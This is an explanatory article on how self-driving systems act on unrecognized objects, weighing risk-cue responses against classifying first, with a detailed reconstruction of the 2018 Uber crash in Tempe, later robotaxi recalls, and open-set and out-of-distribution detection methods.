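# Acting safely on unrecognized inputs before they are classified

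## Whether to classify first or respond to danger first

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and other machines that act on sensor data usually identify an object before deciding how to respond to it. When such a machine eventually meets something it cannot identify, it can keep trying to classify the object or respond immediately to signs of danger that do not depend on what the object is, and this choice matters most when time is short. For example, the machine could slow down because the object is in its path.

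A car is doing 50 km/h on a city street. Forty metres ahead, a low, pale shape in its lane could be a plastic bag, a dog or a crouching child. The car covers about 14 metres a second, so it will reach the shape in 2.9 seconds if present speeds and directions stay the same. Engineers call this the time to collision. A hard stop on a dry road (say, shedding 7 metres per second of speed every second) takes about 14 metres, which leaves roughly 1.9 seconds to work out what the shape is before the car has to brake.

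### From sensing to braking

The usual steps are to detect, recognize and classify objects and events, then prepare and execute a response. This sequence appears in a definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, which adapted it from the car industry's reference text on driving automation. In the car above, detection picks the shape out of the camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and draws a box around it. Classification gives the box a label. Prediction uses the label to estimate where the shape will go next, since a bag drifts with the wind, a dog may bolt, and a child may stand up and run. Planning chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and the controls then steer or brake. All this repeats many times a second. According to Motional's *Driverlessed chapter 7 outside your ride*, the company's robotaxis recompute the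 predicted path of every object 10 times a second.

An unrecognized shape can stall the chain at several points. The detector may never draw a box around it. Most deployed detectors learn to find and name objects together, from a fixed list of categories, and *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) points out that such a detector may fail to report debris or fallen cargo, so the planning software has no reason to slow down. The shape may also get a box with the wrong label. If a child is labeled "bag", the predicted path and planned speed will both be wrong. Subtler mistakes have the same effect. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) describes detectors that label wheelchair users as pedestrians or cyclists, who move differently. Finally, the label may keep changing, from "bag" to "dog" to "unknown" and back, and each reclassification can give the planner a new forecast before it has acted on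 the old one. This happened in the seconds before a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Current systems follow the chain less strictly than the diagram suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the leading companies now train large networks end to end, using errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part, and that the parts often pass each other learned strings of numbers where older designs used hand-written labels. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data alongside a slower vision-language model for rare and puzzling scenes. So not every response has to wait for a label. But a learned forecast of how a shape will move still depends on examples of similar shapes, so forecasting remains difficult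 when the training data had none.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

A closed-set classifier must give every input a label from a fixed list, even when none fits. Typically it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the labels are bag, dog and child, and their raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities of the listed labels always add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

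The largest percentage, 67 here, is the confidence score. It measures how far the best label on the list beats its rivals, not how well that label fits the input. Subtracting ten from all three raw scores makes the evidence for every label far weaker, but softmax still returns 67, 24 and 9. This helps explain why softmax classifiers are often "confidently wrong" on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) put it in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. An OOD input comes from a different source or population than the training data, but it need not be a new kind of object. A child at night is an OOD input for a model trained on daytime pictures, even though "child" is on its list.

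Open-set recognition aims to classify inputs from known categories and reject inputs that belong to none of them. The standard rule, as *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes it, uses a score for how well the input seems to belong to the known classes. If the score is at or above a threshold, the model gives its best known label; otherwise, it answers "unknown". Some systems use the model's confidence as this score. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) does so for driving, treating low-confidence detections as possibly unknown objects. The shape in the lane would be labeled a bag with a threshold of 60%, but unknown with a threshold of 70%.

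Thresholds also determine when a system acts, and changing them trades one kind of error for another. A false alarm (or false positive) is a safety response to something that posed no danger, and a miss (or false negative) is a failure to respond to a danger. Koopman and Fratrik, in a paper excerpted in Safe Autonomy's *Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), list a bouncing drink can, a steel bridge joint and a dust cloud among the causes of false positives, and give collisions between partially automated cars and stationary vehicles as examples of false negatives. A system can mislabel an object without making either error, as when a car mistakes a child for a dog but stops in time.

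The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real dangers are among all the inputs a system meets. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to build a training set with 12,621 objects marked harmful and 213,982 marked harmless, or about 1 harmful object in 18. On this set, a detector that caught 95% of the harmful objects and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would raise about 11,990 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones. If only 1 object in 1,000 were harmful, the same detector would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct one. Real roads probably have a lower base rate than the simulated set, because Taha and colleagues kept only objects in the front camera's view to limit how heavily harmless objects outnumbered harmful ones.

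Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, which doesn't account for the base rate, or how common dangerous objects are. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three dangerous objects get risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The dangerous object scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a dangerous and a harmless object, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. If the car brakes at any score above 0.5, it makes one miss and one false alarm. If each harmless object were replaced with a thousand copies, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but there would be a thousand false alarms. A car whose detector has a respectable AUROC can therefore still brake for harmless objects too often to be acceptable to passengers.

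### The argument for responding first

With these terms in hand, the argument for acting before the label is settled has five premises.

1. Some inputs will go unrecognized, or will keep changing label, and waiting costs time. No list of categories covers everything that turns up on a road. On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At 50 km/h, each half second spent on a better label uses up 7 metres.

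2. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not reliably solve this. The unfamiliar things that most resemble familiar ones are the hardest to catch: Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, describe how models give them unjustifiably high confidence and file them under a known class. Others vanish into the background. Zhang and colleagues took a standard detector and measured how far its confidence scores for real objects stood apart from its scores for background, on a scale where 0 means no separation. For known objects the distance was 0.530. For unknown objects it was 0.126. And even a correct "unknown" does not tell the planner whether to brake.

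3. A system can read signs of danger without a label. Such a sign is a risk cue: a measurable sign of possible harm that does not depend on what category the input belongs to. Time to collision is one. Taha and colleagues use another, a zone in front of the car that reaches further as speed rises and swings with the steering angle; they mark whatever sits far enough inside it as harmful, be it a car or a hay bale. Other traffic can supply a cue too. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, consider the case where all the cars ahead slow down and steer away, which points to an obstruction before anyone knows what it is.

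4. Some response is acceptable whatever the input turns out to be. Easing off the accelerator is right for a child, sensible for a dog and a small waste for a bag. Google's test cars worked this way in 2014. Their sensors could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014) reported, so the car would try to drive around either. A prepared action of this kind, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person, is a fallback response when a system uses it because it cannot trust normal operation.

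5. The expected harm of delay exceeds that of false alarms. "Expected" means weighted by probability: a small chance of hitting a child can outweigh a large chance of braking for a bag, depending on the numbers.

The car should therefore begin a safe response as soon as the risk cues warrant one, and keep classifying as it responds. If it then classifies the object as a bag, it can speed up again.

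The argument depends on all of these claims. If labels always arrived in time, there would be no delay to avoid, and if detectors of unfamiliar inputs were dependable, a car could wait until an input was flagged as unknown and respond then. If the risk cues actually relied on labels, they would fail on the unrecognized inputs they are meant for. If no single response suited both the bag and the child, acting early would be a guess. And if acting early did more harm than waiting, the car that waits would be safer. Sinha and colleagues strengthen the argument by noting that a robot must always choose some action, even when it has reason to distrust its own perception. Holding speed while the classifier works is also a choice, and it brings the car 14 metres closer every second.

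### The argument for classifying first

Defenders of classification reply that a single label conveys a lot about what an object is likely to do next. Koopman and Fratrik write, "Pedestrians tend to walk into the roadway. Bushes, not so much." A car that cannot tell them apart must either slow for every bush or assume that every pedestrian will stand still. Time to collision does not solve this problem, because it assumes that everything keeps its present speed and direction. That assumption is fair for a parked van but poor for a child on the kerb, who is not on a collision course until stepping out. Knowing that it is a child justifies slowing down before that happens.

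Labels also help in estimating how severe a collision would be. Taha and colleagues placed unfamiliar objects in their simulated streets, including a shopping bag and a container, and a rule based on position alone treats the two alike. They say that harm depends partly on the nature of the object, and call their zone a simplified first step. Cars in service do estimate severity and act on the estimate. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists a "low damage score" given to the object by the perception system among the conditions for such a collision. Defenders of classification would say that the car needed a better model of what a pole is, but someone who favours responding first can also cite this case, since the pole stood in the car's intended path and a cruder rule would have avoided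 it.

Choosing the right response can also require knowing what the object is. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the right move is still to turn around or take another route. A car can't infer that from the geometry of the free lane. Google's 2014 cars registered pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, which was enough to avoid hitting a police officer but not to notice the officer waving for traffic to stop.

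The last objection is that a system that reacts to everything is unusable. Many harmless things on the road briefly look like obstacles, and *Semantic-Drive* notes that conventional perception software often filters out static objects as noise to limit false positives. Sudden braking can also hurt people. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites US workplace-safety records of at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from unexpected braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test vehicles in 2024 and 2025. Zoox test drivers said in July 2026 that their cars still braked too hard, at almost any speed, when the software detected something incorrectly.

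## The Tempe crash: how changing labels delayed braking

Fear of needless braking also shaped the software of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was still more than twice its stopping distance away. For most of that time, the software kept changing how it labeled her, and the car did nothing to avoid her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs.

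The car was a Volvo XC90 carrying an experimental driving system, with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself north along a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. One Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Herzberg, 49, had left the central median and was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk.

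### Five and a half seconds

The readings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system used the label "other" for objects it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
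| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar was the first sensor to detect Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres out from the median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had come out of a bend and was 74 metres away, and she had just stepped into the lane beside the car's. More than two seconds later, the system still had not predicted that she would be in the car's path.

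At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path, the steering plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

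The car had lost a few miles an hour by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Why the forecasts kept failing

Uber's software predicted each object's path from a goal, which depended on the object's label, and a tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already seen it. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. A single position isn't enough to calculate speed or direction, so until the object had kept the same label for more than one reading, the software usually predicted that it would stay still. This is why the software predicted at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds that Herzberg would stay still, and each time predicted a moment later that she would travel along the next lane.

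The NTSB's positions and lane widths imply that the pedestrian was in fact walking steadily, more or less straight across the road, at roughly 1.7 metres a second. A program that kept her earlier positions and extended a line through them could have predicted more than three seconds before impact that she would be in the car's path, however it classified her. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University. Ladkin wrote that because the software restarted her trajectory at each new label, it could have no rule that began "whatever we think it is" and went on to predict a collision.

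Uber's software also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. It counted them as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. It therefore treated unknown objects as less dangerous than known ones, since it allowed that a "vehicle" in the next lane might move. According to an NTSB footnote, the reasoning was that if the system does not know what an object is, it does not know where the object is heading either. That seems like a reason to allow for more possible movements, but the software allowed for none. It planned to pass Herzberg on the right because it assumed she would stay where she was.

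Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, wondered why anyone needed the longer list of labels. Driscoll suggested that, as things stood, there were only two kinds of object: those that pose a collision hazard and those a car can safely hit, such as plastic bags and blowing snow. Even with two labels, Driscoll doubted that software would soon be able to tell a thick streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift in time.

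A correct label might not have saved Herzberg, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it labeled that person a pedestrian without interruption. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained operators for such encounters with motorized dummies. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, along with signs telling people not to cross.

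News coverage sometimes described this fault more broadly than the NTSB did. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final analysis found that the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere but could not assign them the goal of crossing the road. Of the system's faults, this one is the weakest argument against classification, since the obvious fix is a better model of what pedestrians do.

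### The one-second wait

The remaining fault took effect only after the software had detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. In an emergency, the car did not brake for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber called this action suppression. The company told investigators that it had added the feature because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme maneuvers.

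NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes what the car was supposed to do next. If braking as hard as its limits allowed could now avoid the collision, it would do so. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the speed of impact.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency, by definition, called for a stronger response than the limits allowed, and a second's wait at 45 mph brought the car 20 metres closer to the hazard. Unless the hazard moved away or turned out to be false, waiting almost guaranteed the gentle response. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned action can be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are common. It objected to combining the wait with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable.

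The operator was meant to be the main safeguard during that second, but the car gave no signal that it had begun. IEEE Spectrum described an alert at that moment, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this. The car also had no backup, because Uber disabled the XC90's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It did so because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands.

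Uber had some reason to worry about abrupt stops. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed needless braking. Ladkin also acknowledged that a car that brakes hard where a human driver wouldn't is likely to cause many rear-end crashes.

### How late the car could have braked

At 45 mph a car covers 20.1 metres a second. Stopping from speed $v$ at a steady deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, so at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² the car needed $20.1^2/14$, or about 29 metres. At 45 mph it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it could have started braking that long before impact and still stopped in time.

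The jerk limit meant that the car had to start braking earlier to stop in time. If braking can only build up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². (This matches the previous figure by coincidence.) During the build-up, the car covers about 26 metres and slows by only 4.9 m/s. It then needs another 16.5 metres to stop from the remaining 15.2 m/s. The total is about 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed.

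Both figures assume that the car held 45 mph until it braked, that the brakes responded immediately, and that the car had to stop short of a fixed point without steering. But the car was already slowing a little for the turn, and brakes take time to work. Herzberg was also moving, so even a late slowdown might have given her time to get out of the car's path.

At 2.1 seconds before impact, the deadline for braking under Uber's limits, the software labeled her a "bicycle" and predicted that she would ride up the next lane. It registered an emergency at 1.2 seconds, which was too late by either figure. Removing the one-second wait would therefore not have let the car stop within those limits, because the time it needed had passed while the labels were changing.

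The car could still have hit her more slowly. On the same assumptions, braking at the full 7 m/s² starting 1.2 seconds before the crash would have cut the impact speed from 45 mph to about 18 mph. With the jerk limit in force, the impact speed would have fallen only to about 36 mph, so the limit would have removed most of the benefit of braking immediately.

Uber's limits were also well below what the car could do. Tempe police worked out that it could average 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it stops in about 22 metres, and 1.2 seconds before impact it had about 24 metres left. On paper, then, full braking at that moment would have stopped it just short of Herzberg. The margin is less than a tenth of a second, though, and real brakes would probably have used that up. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is how long a full stop at 0.92 g takes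 from 44 mph, not how far ahead of the impact braking has to begin.)

Volvo's simulations suggest that hard braking, even late, would have prevented the collision or made it much slower. The company tested its own emergency braking, the system Uber had disabled, against 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 runs the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the scene on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

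The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system also detects pedestrians and cyclists as such. The simulations are therefore better evidence for braking hard at the last moment than for braking for an object that has not been classified.

### What Uber changed

Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads the day after the crash. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them along with the label to forecast the object's path. It could also now predict that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crosswalk.

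Engineers had also removed action suppression, after trying waits of less than a second. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the arithmetic above, the new limit alone would have moved the last moment for braking at Tempe from 2.1 seconds before impact to 1.6.

At the NTSB's prompting, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking with more than 4 seconds left, and avoided the crash.

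This result doesn't prove that labels don't matter, because the new software got the label right, and early. The replay therefore cannot separate the value of keeping the tracking history from the value of a better classifier. The NTSB notes that this version also contained other changes. A cleaner experiment would feed the original sequence of wrong labels into the new forecasting code and see whether the car still braked. Herzberg's steady walk suggests that it would have, but that is a guess based on a few positions.

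Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression, together with its other changes, had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. Such false alarms were the reason for the wait. But the statement covers driving at up to 25 mph, where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. At the lower speed, fewer objects are likely to come close enough, soon enough, to look like an emergency, so the result may not hold at the speed the car was travelling in Tempe.

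### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. Its statement of probable cause does not mention labels. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and she looked up from the final glance about a second before impact. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would likely have avoided the crash or at least made it less severe.

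The board also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company's risk assessment was inadequate, its supervision of operators was ineffective, and it had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division. The other factors the board listed were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

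The board also found that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its software, including an inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path.

The Tempe crash had many causes, and a person watching the road would probably have prevented it despite the software's faults. But it does show that a car can track an object for more than five seconds, with enough room to stop, and still fail to brake because its forecasts depend on a label that keeps changing. This is good evidence for the earlier argument that waiting for a label can do serious harm.

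One crash can't show how often changing labels delay braking. It also can't show whether a car that braked for every unsettled label would be safer over millions of miles, because the log of a fatal crash doesn't include the needless stops that rule would have caused on other nights. Uber's replay also supports the reasonable argument that a better classifier would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB's view was that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, so developers should expect it to fail and provide other layers of protection.

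### Labels in later recalls

In several later recalls, a label or something like it determined how a car responded. None of them matches the Tempe crash, where the label kept changing as the car approached the pedestrian.

A Waymo car's collision with a utility pole in Phoenix is a partial parallel, because the car had given the pole a low damage score. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision also required a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and nothing else nearby that the car would steer away from.

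A damage score is not a category, and the filing contains no mention of relabeling or delay. Waymo updated the software and added hard road edges to its maps around such poles. Those edges should keep a car away from a pole regardless of the score.

Rivian's 2025 recall concerned driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the driving. That May, a Rivian R1S was using its hands-free system in stop-and-go traffic. According to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), a misclassification caused a "one-time functional limitation". Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi (2025) reported that the system had misclassified a slow-moving vehicle and that the driver failed to maintain control. Rivian issued a software update.

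The Avride robotaxi crashes are no evidence either way about labeling faults, because neither the US road-safety regulator's account nor the company's recall report mentions classification. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Avride in May 2026, after 16 crashes. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles and striking stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the defect to inaccurate sideways maneuvers that the software could make "with high confidence", and the company's remedy was to restrict those maneuvers.

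Two more Waymo recalls are unclear on the same point. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains and gates, and attributes them to either how the software detected these objects or how it responded. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle, which two Waymo cars hit within minutes of each other in December 2023. The software may have mispredicted the truck's motion, but the report does not include the label it gave the truck.

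In the most serious of the later cases, the software mislabeled an event. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her too. Its software then had to decide whether to stay put or pull over, based partly on the type of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet.

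The engineering firm Exponent later found that one of the car's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. A much cruder check, which needed no information about what was under the car, caused it to stop when it did. The left rear wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the other wheels. According to the investigators' report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*, the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car long before its search for a place to pull over would have ended.

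## How systems detect inputs they were never trained on

Uber's software labeled Herzberg more than once as an object it could not identify. If a detector could pick out unfamiliar things reliably and early, a car would have less need to act on signs of danger alone. It could drive normally among familiar objects and slow down whenever the detector flagged something else. Researchers have been building such detectors for more than a decade, and the best now catch nearly everything that looks very different from their training data. They still miss more than half of the unfamiliar things in the hardest recent test, where those things closely resemble familiar ones.

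### New categories and changed conditions

Both open-set recognition and OOD detection should reject a new category, such as a tumbleweed shown to a model that knows only bags, dogs and children. Only OOD detection should also flag a known category under changed conditions, such as a dog behind a scratched lens. Researchers call a new category a semantic shift and a change of conditions a covariate shift. For a model trained on daytime pictures of bags, dogs and children, the correct results would be:

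| Input | Open-set recognition | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Child by day | Label "child" | Accept |
| Child at night | Label "child" | Flag |
| Tumbleweed by day | Reject | Flag |

The two tasks give different answers for the child at night, and a car's passengers would probably prefer the open-set answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that engineers design image models to give the same outputs when only the conditions change. Using those outputs to detect a change of conditions works against the design. A car that treated every wet evening as unfamiliar would be correct by definition, but it would rarely reach normal driving speed.

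Many papers do not clearly separate new categories from changes in the source of the images, which makes their results hard to compare. A detector can score well on a test of new categories because the new pictures came from a different camera or website.

### Open space and OpenMax

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues formally defined the problem. They started from the fact that an ordinary classifier draws boundaries between the classes it knows, and those boundaries extend forever. If a boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds, the classifier labels everything on the dog side a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training data. In the paper's illustration, a raccoon falls on that side and is labeled a dog.

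They call the region far from the training data "open space". For a function $f$ that equals 1 where it recognizes a dog and 0 elsewhere, they define open space risk as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the known dogs. The ratio is the share of the region labeled "dog" that lies far from any known dog.

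Suppose a model measures a single feature, and values from 3 to 7 are close to known dogs. A rule that labels everything from 3 to 103 "dog" covers a range of 100, of which 96 is open space, so its open space risk is 96%. A rule that stops at 8 has a risk of 20%. A function could also keep the risk low by recognizing almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two.

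Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied this idea to deep networks with a method called OpenMax. It replaces softmax with a version that has room for "unknown". The preparation happens once, after training:

1. For each known class, collect the training images that the network labels correctly, and record the raw scores it gives each image for every class. Average these lists of scores to get a typical pattern for the class. A hammerhead shark, for instance, also scores fairly high as a great white shark and very low as a baseball.
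2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class's typical pattern. Take the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used 20 per class) and fit a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an input is an outlier for that class.

When a new input arrives, OpenMax does the following:

3. Compute the raw scores, and find the outlier probability for each of the highest-scoring classes (ten, in their tests).
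4. Reduce each of those scores in proportion to its outlier probability, with a smaller reduction for lower-ranked classes. Add up everything removed, and make the total the raw score of a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The shape in the road from earlier had raw scores of 2 for bag, 1 for dog and 0 for child. Suppose its pattern of scores is unusual for a bag, with an outlier probability of 90%, and somewhat unusual for a dog, at 50%. Ignoring the adjustment for rank, the bag score falls to 0.2 and the dog score to 0.5, and "unknown" receives the amounts removed, 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The new probabilities are 72% for unknown, 12% for dog, 7% for child and 9% for bag, down from 67% for bag under ordinary softmax.

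Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. 50,000 belonged to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and 15,000 came from categories the network had not been trained on. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks label with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best possible threshold, or about 4% of the total. It did especially well on the fooling images, because artificially raising one category's score does not reproduce the whole pattern of scores.

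Bendale and Boult's system did badly on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. They say it will probably not reject a new species of shark, because the new species produces nearly the same pattern as a familiar shark.

### Better classifiers also reject better

Classifiers that are more accurate on the categories they were trained on also tend to be better at detecting inputs from other categories. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) measured the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. It was 0.95 across several methods and small standard datasets. On ImageNet, across networks of very different designs, it was 0.88 when the unknown categories were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not.

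Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate model also tends to have better-calibrated confidence, so its low confidence is a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. On one test with 20 known and 180 unknown categories of small pictures, the standard softmax method had a published AUROC of 57.7%. They raised this to 82.7% with longer training, more varied images and similar improvements. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability raised it to 83.0%, above the specialized methods they compared it with.

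A better classifier may reduce the need to brake early, but its detection of unknown inputs is still unreliable. With Vaze and colleagues' improved method, AUROC on ImageNet was 78.7% for unknown categories dissimilar to the known ones and 72.8% for similar ones. At 72.8%, a randomly chosen unknown image scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen known one over a quarter of the time. Vaze and colleagues warn against relying exclusively on such models in practice.

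They also found that how closely unknown categories resemble known ones affects detection far more than how many there are. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown categories lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while switching from dissimilar to similar ones lowered it by 5 to 6. So a detector may have less trouble on a road with many kinds of strange objects than on a road with a few that look like objects it was trained on.

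### Three ways to score an input

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors use an already trained classifier, compute a score for each input, and compare that score with a threshold. Three of the best-known scores date from 2016 to 2020, and newer detectors build on them.

**Maximum softmax probability**, $\max_k p_k$, is the probability a classifier assigns to its top label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made it the standard point of comparison, but also warned that it is misleading when read on its own. It is more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating the chance that the label is right.

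**The energy score** uses the raw scores $z_k$ before softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy means stronger evidence for the known labels. If all the raw scores drop by the same amount, the energy rises by that amount, while the softmax probabilities don't change.

**Mahalanobis distance** uses features, the internal numbers from which the network calculates its raw scores. If $h$ is the list of features for an input, $\mu_c$ the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how the features normally vary, the squared distance to the nearest class is

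$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The 2018 paper *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* introduced a score for detecting inputs unlike the training data. When the features vary independently, you calculate the score by squaring each feature's difference from the average, dividing by that feature's variance, and adding up the results.

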